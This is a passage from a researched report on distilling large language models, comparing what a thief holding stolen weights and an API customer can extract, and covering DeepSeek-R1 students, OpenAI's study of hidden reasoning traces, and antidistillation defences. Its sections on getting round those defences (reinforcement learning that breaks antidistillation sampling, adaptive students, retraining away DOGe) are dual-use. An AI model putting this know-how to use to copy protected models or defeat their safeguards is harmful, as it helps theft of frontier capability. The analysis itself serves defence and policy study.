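On-policy distillation takes 9 times less computation if the trainer already has the extra text, and about 30 times less if the teacher has to write it. Scoring runs efficiently in parallel, so Thinking Machines estimates that the ninefold saving is closer to 18-fold in GPU hours. The operation counts imply that the teacher scored roughly 1.3 billion tokens.

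These savings depend partly on an extrapolation. Nobody trained the 2-million-prompt student, so its score is an estimate that extends the trend of the shorter runs. Thinking Machines calls the estimate optimistic for text, since progress could stall. But training on text can take a student this size past 70 per cent. DeepSeek's text-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 86 per cent, with an unspecified number of prompts.

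The other assumption is that the teacher was Qwen3-32B, the model whose computation the table counts. Thinking Machines actually used Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better as a teacher. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student model, and Alibaba had already distilled it from larger teachers. The replication therefore shows that the method takes little compute when the teacher and student are closely related and equal in size, but not that a much larger teacher would do as well.

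A second experiment used an even more similar teacher and student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. It came close to the teacher's AIME score even when all 5,120 of its training answers were to a single prompt. This suggests that lacking the developer's training prompts might not badly handicap a thief, at least when the student starts from similar weights.

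### Against the same teacher's text

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training methods using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and set of about 17,000 mathematics prompts. Before training, the student averaged 15.6 per cent on four competition tests. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised this to 17.3 per cent, while on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8 per cent.

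This is a large advantage for the holder of the weights, but the text-only student trained on a small, fixed set of answers. Thinking Machines' student trained on 400,000 prompts before it reached 60 per cent on AIME. Hong and colleagues also tested their own text-only method, in which the teacher writes grading criteria and marks the student's answers against them. That student averaged 45.9 per cent. If other groups can reproduce this result, much of the advantage of on-policy distillation comes from training the student on its own text, which an API customer can also do.

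### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a better teacher does not always improve the student. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text. The student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap with its teacher when that teacher was a copy of the same model improved by reinforcement learning. It gained nothing from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than the improved copy.

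Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the two DeepSeek models learning the same things from the same data. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model became a useful teacher. They also ran the experiment in reverse, with the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than this student, but learning from it returned the student to the level it had before reinforcement learning. In effect, the student replaced its own better reasoning habits with the teacher's.

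A stolen frontier model would have plenty to teach a small student, but its way of reasoning might be too different. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain why this matters. After one small update, the probability q of the sampled token changes by an amount between

η|A|q(1 − q)² and 2η|A|q(1 − q)²

where A is its score and η the learning rate. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.3, its probability rises by at least 0.16η when the student samples it. If the student gives it 0.001, the minimum rise is 0.007η, even though the score is six times higher. The student also samples it 300 times less often. In the ice cube example, training discourages "add" but doesn't show the student what to write instead.

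The remedy is to train the student on the teacher's text first. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, and it ended up performing much better than a student that skipped this step. Alibaba and Thinking Machines also started with the teacher's text. The method therefore still includes training on that text, even for someone who has the teacher's weights.

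The choice of prompts also matters. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems the students were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, although in most of them the students kept getting closer to the teacher's probabilities. The same setup raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the researchers didn't concentrate the training on failures.

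### Unreliable scores on strange text

The method assumes that the teacher can judge text it would never have written. Fu and colleagues show an answer in which the student repeats the same words in a loop. The teacher gives the repeated words high probabilities because another repetition is the most likely continuation. Zhang and colleagues call this spurious agreement, and describe students that overlap closely with the teacher while their answers grow long and repetitive.

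Li and colleagues measured how quickly a teacher's advantage over the student shrinks as the student's answer gets longer. They took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable late in the run with limits of 10,000 and 15,000.

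Researchers disagree about whether the scores track correctness. One measure is how often a correct answer outranks a wrong one, where 50 per cent is chance. Hong and colleagues ranked answers by the teacher's log-probability and found a rate of 35 per cent. Li and colleagues found 73 and 75 per cent, but they subtracted the student's log-probability from the teacher's, as the training does, which may explain some of the difference. The 75 per cent figure came from the 7-billion-parameter teacher whose student learned nothing, so scores that usually rank correct answers higher may still be hard to learn from.

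Agent tasks that require many actions in sequence make the problem worse. *TCOD* (2026) describes errors that compound across turns until the student is outside the range where its teacher is reliable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that longer training did not help, and proposes having the teacher write some of the turns early in training. The decline may not be steady, though. On 456 simulated customer-service tasks in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026), the teacher's signal held up across turns until the student's first wrong action.

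Scoring the student's own text can also work for agent tasks. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, raising its success rate from 21.9 to 90.6 per cent. The teacher was another version of the same model and scored 95.3 per cent.

### The access it takes

An API supports this training only if it returns a log-probability for every token of an answer that the customer submits. If it returned log-probabilities only for its own text but let the customer supply the start of an answer, the customer could submit each prefix in turn and request one more token. A 4,000-token answer would then take 4,000 calls and about 8 million input tokens.

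Thinking Machines sells this kind of scoring through Tinker, its training service, for the open-weight models it hosts. Hong and colleagues say that frontier models increasingly return only text. When they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a teacher, they used only its text.

Mismatched tokens are a problem here too, even when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. Fu and colleagues used such a teacher, which averaged 56.0 on five mathematics benchmarks. Basic on-policy distillation raised the student's average from 28.2 to 36.4. Ignoring mismatched special tokens, such as end-of-text markers, raised it to 40.7.

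Someone with the weights can also compare the models' probabilities for several tokens at each position. The choice of tokens depends on the loss. As Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains, forward KL uses the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL uses the student's. An API that returns only the teacher's most likely tokens may therefore leave out some that reverse KL needs.

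It is unclear how much the extra probabilities help. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens. Fu and colleagues did better by comparing the teacher's most likely tokens, but their average of 41.7 on five benchmarks was only one point higher than they got by ignoring the mismatched special tokens. Zhang and colleagues switched to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in programming. In these experiments, most of the benefit seems to come from being able to score the student's text at all.

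### The size of the teachers

Scoring the student's text takes a small part of the training time when the teacher is small. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher and 1,043 seconds with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, because generating the student's text took most of the time. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a run with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 processors.

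With a frontier teacher, scoring the student's text would probably take more computation than generating that text and training the student, as it would in pretraining. The thief would also need enough hardware to hold the whole teacher in memory throughout training.

The measured gains come from open-weight teachers of moderate size. Typical examples are the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 models in *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), and the largest teacher in the Qwen3 work has 235 billion parameters. Developers also use the method on bigger models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers. Nvidia was combining specialists into one large model, however, and none of the comparisons above distils a frontier-size teacher into a student small enough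 for a laptop.

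## DeepSeek-R1 and small models trained on reasoning text alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its new reasoning model, R1, into six smaller models by fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models on text alone. DeepSeek had R1's weights, so it could also have had R1 score the students' text token by token. Fine-tuning on text doesn't require the teacher's weights, so an API customer who could see the teacher's full reasoning could use the same method.

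### 800,000 written samples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the text. A version of R1 that had finished its first stage of reinforcement learning wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked some answers, and DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 checked others against a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 samples. About 200,000 more, partly reused from V3's fine-tuning data, covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks.

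| Subject | Samples | Average tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, 92 per cent of them in mathematics and programming. Creating it took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 142,000 for training R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero.

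DeepSeek already needed this text to fine-tune R1 itself, which may be why it didn't use R1's probabilities. Those probabilities would also have been awkward to use, because the students were Qwen and Llama models with their own tokenizers.

Each student was trained on the samples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives percentage scores on the same kinds of test as the Qwen3 comparison, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for reference.

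| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
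| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The 14-billion-parameter student kept 87 per cent of R1's AIME score with about a fiftieth of its total parameters. Students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, lost much more, but still beat GPT-4o in mathematics and programming and roughly equalled it in science. The two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so some of their mathematical skill came from the starting weights.

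These scores are now out of date. DeepSeek later trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on reasoning text, and it scored higher on AIME 2024 than the original R1. Researchers now use newer problems. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) examines Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with up to 12 billion on 93 problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions. It asks why small models still fail when they have 32,000 tokens in which to reason. They may be poor at noticing and abandoning an unproductive approach, or they may need information that further reasoning can't recover. If the second explanation is right, a small student could copy its teacher's way of reasoning and still lack the facts the teacher uses.

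### The same model trained by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The model generated 512 answers per step, or over 5 million in total, about six times as many as the distilled student trained on.

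| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1's text | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scored higher than the other model on every test. The third column gives the score when a model attempts each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts. The student's lead there is almost as large as on single attempts, so it doesn't come only from greater consistency on problems the other model could also usually solve.

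Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model already sometimes produces, which puts a weak model at a disadvantage. In DeepSeek's early trials, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. In a more successful experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's text scored far higher, at 55.5 per cent, though it started from a newer model.

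Training on text that includes the full reasoning can therefore transfer a great deal of ability, and for models of this size it worked better than learning without a teacher. The experiment doesn't show how much access to the weights would have added, because DeepSeek published no student trained on R1's probabilities. The nearest evidence is the Qwen3 comparison, in which on-policy distillation improved a student that had already trained on its teachers' text.

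### How many examples a student needs

A much smaller set of text can also have a large effect. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them. This was distillation from a closed model through its API, which at the time returned the model's reasoning. They removed failed and badly formatted samples, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the 24,496 that remained, they picked questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. They also included samples from a few sources they considered especially good, for a final set of 1,000.

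Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 samples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and its GPQA-Diamond score from 49.0 to 56.6. The researchers then lengthened its reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop. This raised the AIME score to 56.7, close to the 60.0 they measured for Gemini itself.

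The choice of samples seemed to matter more than their number. Training on a random thousand from the same collection gave 36.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 50.0 per cent for the chosen thousand and 53.3 per cent for all 59,000. The full set's lead over the chosen thousand is one problem out of 30, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so a large benefit from more data is still possible.

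Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because the model had already learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and fine-tuning only activated that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. Some of that pretraining text may come from other models, as DeepSeek acknowledges of the web pages it used for V3. But Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning models, so its improvement under reinforcement learning suggests that exposure to their reasoning traces isn't essential.

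If the explanation is right, a smaller model should need more examples because it has less ability to activate. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check. The project produced a series of public reasoning datasets and trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen students on them. The next table compares these students' AIME 2024 scores with those of DeepSeek, s1 and Bespoke Labs, which trained students of two sizes on R1's text.

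| Training set | Examples | 7-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 | not tested | 50.0 |
| Bespoke Labs | 17,000 | 14.3 | 63.3 |
| First OpenThoughts set | 114,000 | 29.3 | not given |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| Second OpenThoughts set | 1 million | 60.7 | not given |
| Third OpenThoughts set | 1.2 million | 69.0 | not given |

The larger student led by 49 points with 17,000 examples and by 17 points with 800,000. These figures don't give an exact learning curve, because the rows in the table differ in their questions and in how the developers ran the test, and the third OpenThoughts set also had a different teacher. But the difference between the two leads is too large to be noise from a 30-problem test. Thinking Machines' 8-billion-parameter student, fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts, fits the pattern too.

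The thousand-example result is therefore of little use for predicting how well a student meant for a laptop would perform. On current evidence, a student of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on reasoning text alone needs hundreds of thousands of traces to reason well. At the average length of DeepSeek's samples, a million traces would total more than 5 billion tokens, and an API customer would have to buy them all.

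### Choosing the text and the teacher

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out what makes good reasoning text. In each, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

The source of the questions strongly affected how well the student performed. A student trained on R1's answers to one set of programming questions averaged 27.5 on programming tests, while a student trained on its answers to another set averaged 7.0. Taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. When questions ran short, the researchers could sample several answers to each, which enlarged a dataset at least sixteenfold and brought significant gains.

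Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, though DeepSeek had taken care to remove them. The s1 results also suggest that filtering matters little, since only 53.6 per cent of the answers in its thousand samples were correct. Apparently a student model can learn a useful method from a solution that ends in a mistake. This helps API customers, who often have no answer key.

A better model also wasn't always a better teacher. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, scored lower than R1 on the target tests but produced better students. Guha and colleagues used it to write the 1.2 million examples in their third dataset. The student trained on them, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 on 12 tests, against 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Some of that lead may come from the test setup, because Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 per cent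 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek's student, where DeepSeek had reported 49.1. Using DeepSeek's figure reduces OpenThinker3-7B's lead on that test from 20.5 points to less than 5.

The mismatch may be worse for even smaller students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) finds that small models can learn worse from strong reasoners. It tests students of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, comparing long reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview with shorter answers by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and large teachers with small ones from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 models of 72 and 3 billion parameters. The finding resembles the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured with soft targets, so the problem seems to affect both kinds of access.

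DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student shows that a very small model can still benefit from a very strong reasoner's text, at least with 800,000 samples. DeepSeek didn't test a weaker teacher on it, which might have worked better. If weaker teachers do suit small students, a thief has another reason to distil a mid-sized model first and use it as the teacher.

### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

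Earlier research had been much less encouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that training open models on a proprietary model's text improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions much more than their factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitation models' answers from the proprietary model's. The researchers thought closing the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT would require better pretraining, more parameters or better data.

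The most obvious change by 2025 was that the training text could include the teacher's reasoning. An ordinary chat model's answer shows little of this work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a set of mathematics competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7 per cent, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 per cent. A student trained on R1's traces gets the false starts and checks as well as the solution, and learns to use more computation on each problem. Customers whose API withholds the reasoning are closer to their position in 2023, when they had mostly answers to train on.

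The student models had also improved. The 2023 study held that imitation can't make up for a weak base model, and s1 attributes its success to a base model that was already strong. These claims are compatible, because in both, fine-tuning draws out abilities the model learned in pretraining. By 2025, pretraining included far more mathematics and code.

The later studies also used different tests. Their problems had checkable answers, so a confident style doesn't raise the score, and they were mostly in subjects where long reasoning helps most. DeepSeek published its students' scores in mathematics, science and programming, but none for recall of facts. The 2023 finding about factual accuracy may therefore still hold, since a trace about geometry teaches a student little about anything else. No one has trained a 2023 model on 2025 traces, or the reverse, so any estimate of how much each cause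 contributed is a guess.

### Soft targets on reasoning text

Someone with the weights can use both reasoning text and the teacher's probabilities. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) describes combining them. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 1.8-billion-parameter one through its probabilities (soft targets) alone, on a public dataset of questions and answers. In a second run, the training text also included short written explanations of the answers.

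| Training | Average on 27 reasoning tasks |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 17.77% |
| Soft targets, without explanations | 23.10% |
| Soft targets, with explanations | 24.44% |
| Teacher | 47.38% |

The explanations added 1.34 points. With Llama 2 models, soft targets raised the average only when the researchers included explanations, and then by about 5 per cent of its original value. The gains were uneven, and on one arithmetic task the Qwen student's score fell from 8.4 per cent to 0 without explanations and to 2.0 with them. Do and colleagues also saved a version of the student every 1,000 steps and reported the one with the best test score, which probably inflates all the distilled results.

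This experiment differs greatly from a test of R1's probabilities. An OpenAI model wrote the explanations, which were mostly a few lines long, and the teacher only scored them. The experiment also measures what reasoning text adds to soft targets. A thief deciding how to use stolen weights would want to compare students trained on the same reasoning text with and without the teacher's probabilities, but the study doesn't include a student trained on text alone.

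## OpenAI's test of visible output against full reasoning traces

DeepSeek's students learned from R1's complete reasoning. The leading commercial APIs withhold the full reasoning and usually return an answer with a summary of it. In November 2026 OpenAI described an internal study of how much this affects a student. Students trained on the full reasoning usually did better at first, but further training removed much of their lead.

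### What the APIs return

A reasoning model generates its reasoning and its answer as one sequence of tokens. The provider's software separates the two and controls what the customer receives. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can read every token.

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Users of o1 saw a filtered version. According to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, OpenAI's reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's users now normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (the model's exchanges with other software).

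Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The API returns a summary of Claude's reasoning and a "thinking signature" that lets Anthropic's servers look up the raw reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says the summaries make transcripts less useful for training another model.

Google's API still returned a Gemini model's reasoning when Muennighoff and colleagues collected the data for s1. By August 2026, The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* included Google's models among the closed models with hidden reasoning. Outsiders have nevertheless extracted protected reasoning from closed models.

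Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages ordinary customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

### How the study worked

OpenAI's models help people write code and defend computer systems. A student model trained on many harmless answers of this kind might also learn skills useful for attacks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, examines how much more of this cyber capability a student gains when it has the teacher's exact reasoning.

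OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student model. One version trained on the answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users can see, while the other had the exact reasoning traces. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the training material was the teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning and then a round of reinforcement learning that O'Shei calls lightweight.

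After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which student did better depended on the inference budget, or how much computation a student may use to answer. OKDIARIO reports that the student with the exact traces led only at the largest budget tested, and that the other student did better at smaller budgets.

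Other accounts leave out this reversal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports only that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", and O’Shei describes an advantage after both stages without qualification. The reversal matters for small student models because people choose them to save computation. On OKDIARIO's account, a trainer with only the visible output could end up with the better model for quick use with little computation.

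None of these three accounts gives the size of any difference, the names of the teacher, student or benchmarks, or the number of samples each student trained on. They also omit the student's score before distillation, so readers can't tell whether the visible output alone transferred most of the capability.

Full traces are also much longer than summaries, so if both students trained on the same tasks, the one with full traces probably trained on many more tokens. Some of its early lead could come from that extra training. It is unclear from the accounts whether OpenAI adjusted for this.

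OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private, and it published the study alongside new safeguards for that reasoning. But it claims only that the results suggest protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber capability.

### Why the lead might depend on computation

The length of the traces could explain the reversal. A student trained on full traces learns to write thousands of tokens before it answers, while one trained on summaries learns to write far fewer. Suppose that, given enough tokens, the first solves 60 per cent of problems and typically needs 8,000 tokens for each, while the second solves 45 per cent and typically needs 1,000. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the first student usually runs out before it reaches an answer, so the second scores much higher. With a limit of 16,000, the first leads by 15 percentage points.

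Reinforcement learning could also help the student trained without the traces, by letting it develop its own way of working through a problem. On hard problems, though, the student trained on the exact traces may succeed more often at the start, which gives it more correct answers to learn from. That would help explain why it was still ahead at the largest budget.

Both explanations are guesses. To test them, OpenAI would have to publish the length of each student's answers and the scores at each budget.

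### Anthropic's findings on transfer

Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can significantly improve a student model's coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the recent campaigns against Claude collected. The campaigns it gives figures for ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, so this sets only a very loose upper limit on the number needed. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples fall near the bottom of that range.

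The second claim is broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic says a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. OpenAI trained its student models on programming and defensive security, which are much closer to the skills it tested.

Such a transfer is plausible if the student already contains the relevant facts and distillation improves its ability to reason with them, as seemed to happen in s1. A model small enough to run on a laptop may contain too few of those facts to gain much from distillation.

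Anthropic's report doesn't name the models used, give any scores, or specify whether the student models trained on full traces or summaries. Its phrase "can help achieve" could describe a small improvement or a large one. The claim supports OpenAI's general concern but doesn't measure how much the hidden reasoning helps.

### What carries over to stolen weights

The argument that enough sampled text leads to the same student as the teacher's probabilities requires complete text. For a prompt x, the teacher writes reasoning r and then an answer a, with probability

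P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A student trained on full traces minimises

−log Q(r | x) − log Q(a | x, r)

and approaches the teacher's distribution as the number of samples grows. If the API replaces r with a summary s, the loss becomes

−log Q(s | x) − log Q(a | x, s)

With unlimited samples, the student now approaches the teacher's distribution over summaries and answers, and a student that matched it exactly would still answer as well as the teacher. But a small student can't come close to matching it on hard problems, because it has to reach the answer with much less reasoning. If it wrote a 500-token summary instead of reasoning at R1's average length on competition mathematics, it would use about an eighteenth as much computation before answering.

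Buying more summaries therefore doesn't replace the missing reasoning. An API customer has to recover it another way, such as reinforcement learning, which takes computation and tasks with checkable answers. The OpenAI study suggests that even a short round of reinforcement learning recovers a good deal.

The study thus isolates one advantage of having the weights, which is access to all of the text the model generates. An API customer would have the same advantage if the provider returned the exact traces. According to OpenAI's description of the training material, both students learned from text, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the teacher's probabilities or hidden states.

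One also can't add this advantage to the gain that Hong and colleagues measured when a teacher's probabilities scored the student's own text. Their method and reinforcement learning both train a student on text it has written, so their benefits probably overlap. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include a student trained on full traces and with reinforcement learning, then on the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities would still add for a trainer who has the weights.

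Unlimited queries add to this advantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its trainer can obtain and how much computation is available.

### Traces altered to hinder students

A provider could also return the reasoning but change it so that student models learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) does this as the teacher model generates its output, using a small proxy student to predict which tokens would harm an unknown student trained on them.

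Let q(v) be the probability that the proxy gives to token v, and ℓ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect. Training the proxy on v moves its weights by η∇log q(v), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss by

η ∇ℓ · ∇log q(v)

The dot product, Δ(v), is positive if learning the token would make the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then samples from

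p′(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T) · exp(λΔ(v))

where p is its usual distribution at a temperature of 1, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the change. Calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Instead, the provider shifts the proxy's weights slightly in the direction of ∇ℓ and measures how much each token's log-probability changes. This takes two forward passes through the proxy for each token the teacher writes.

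In the example with four tokens, suppose λΔ is −0.5 for A, +1 for B and zero for C and D. With T at 1, A's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and B's rises from 0.25 to 0.57. The teacher still writes tokens that are plausible under its original probabilities, but it is now more likely to write the ones that would harm a student most.

In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the researchers described a setting in which the teacher solved 80 per cent of the test problems. Students trained on its altered traces solved about 45 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for students trained on ordinary samples. The loss is substantial, but the students still learned from traces that were mostly sound.

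The alterations also affect people who read the traces. The talk describes fragments of computer protocol appearing in a problem about schoolchildren and money. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and tokens repeated in loops. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language after an English question. The final answer could still be correct, so checking only the teacher's accuracy doesn't detect the damage.

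Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this drawback. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents PART, which rewrites a trace after the teacher has finished, so the rewriting doesn't affect the teacher's answer. The researchers tested it against students of up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes alterations meant to be harder to detect, so that a trainer would struggle to discard the affected samples. But a customer who reads the reasoning to check the model's work would also have trouble noticing the alterations.

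*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested one such defence, antidistillation sampling. It applied the method at three strengths to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on the outputs. It concluded that reinforcement learning after this training easily breaks the defence. These models are tiny, but the result resembles OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning reduced the disadvantage of a student trained without the exact traces.

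*The Distillation Game* (2026) criticises the usual way of testing these defences, in which the student trains passively on whatever it receives. When the student adapted to the defence, it recovered substantially more ability on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Defences that need a lot of computation also had a considerably smaller advantage over one that needs little, which combines the teacher's predictions with those of a proxy student. The 17-point loss reported for antidistillation sampling may therefore overstate how well it protects against a determined trainer.

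Someone with the weights can avoid antidistillation sampling by running the model with ordinary sampling software, which amounts to setting λ to zero. PART doesn't affect them either, because it operates on the text after the model has written it. Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), by contrast, fine-tunes part of the teacher itself, so that its traces become hard to follow because they abruptly change the subject or repeat a point in other words. A thief who copied these modified weights would copy the defence too, though further training might remove it.

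## Generative adversarial distillation from GPT-5 text

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, November 2025) describes generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a method from Microsoft Research. GAD is a form of on-policy distillation that needs only the teacher's answers, not its probabilities. Later studies have tried cheaper or more detailed kinds of feedback. Most report that their students outperform those simply fine-tuned on the teacher's text, but only one compares its method with training on the same teacher's probabilities.

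### How a learned score replaces probabilities

GAD trains a second model, the discriminator, alongside the student. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output head that turns the last hidden state into a single score for the whole answer.

1. The trainer collects a teacher answer to each prompt.
2. For one pass through the data, the student trains on these answers while the discriminator learns to score them above the student's own.
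3. The student writes eight new answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The discriminator trains on the new answers, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

With y_T for the teacher's answer, y_S for the student's and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the objective is

max over the student, min over D, of E[−log σ(D(x, y_T) − D(x, y_S))]

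The discriminator D lowers this quantity by widening the gap between the two scores. The student raises it by writing answers that score as high as the teacher's.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator's score is

D*(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log Q(y|x) + c(x)

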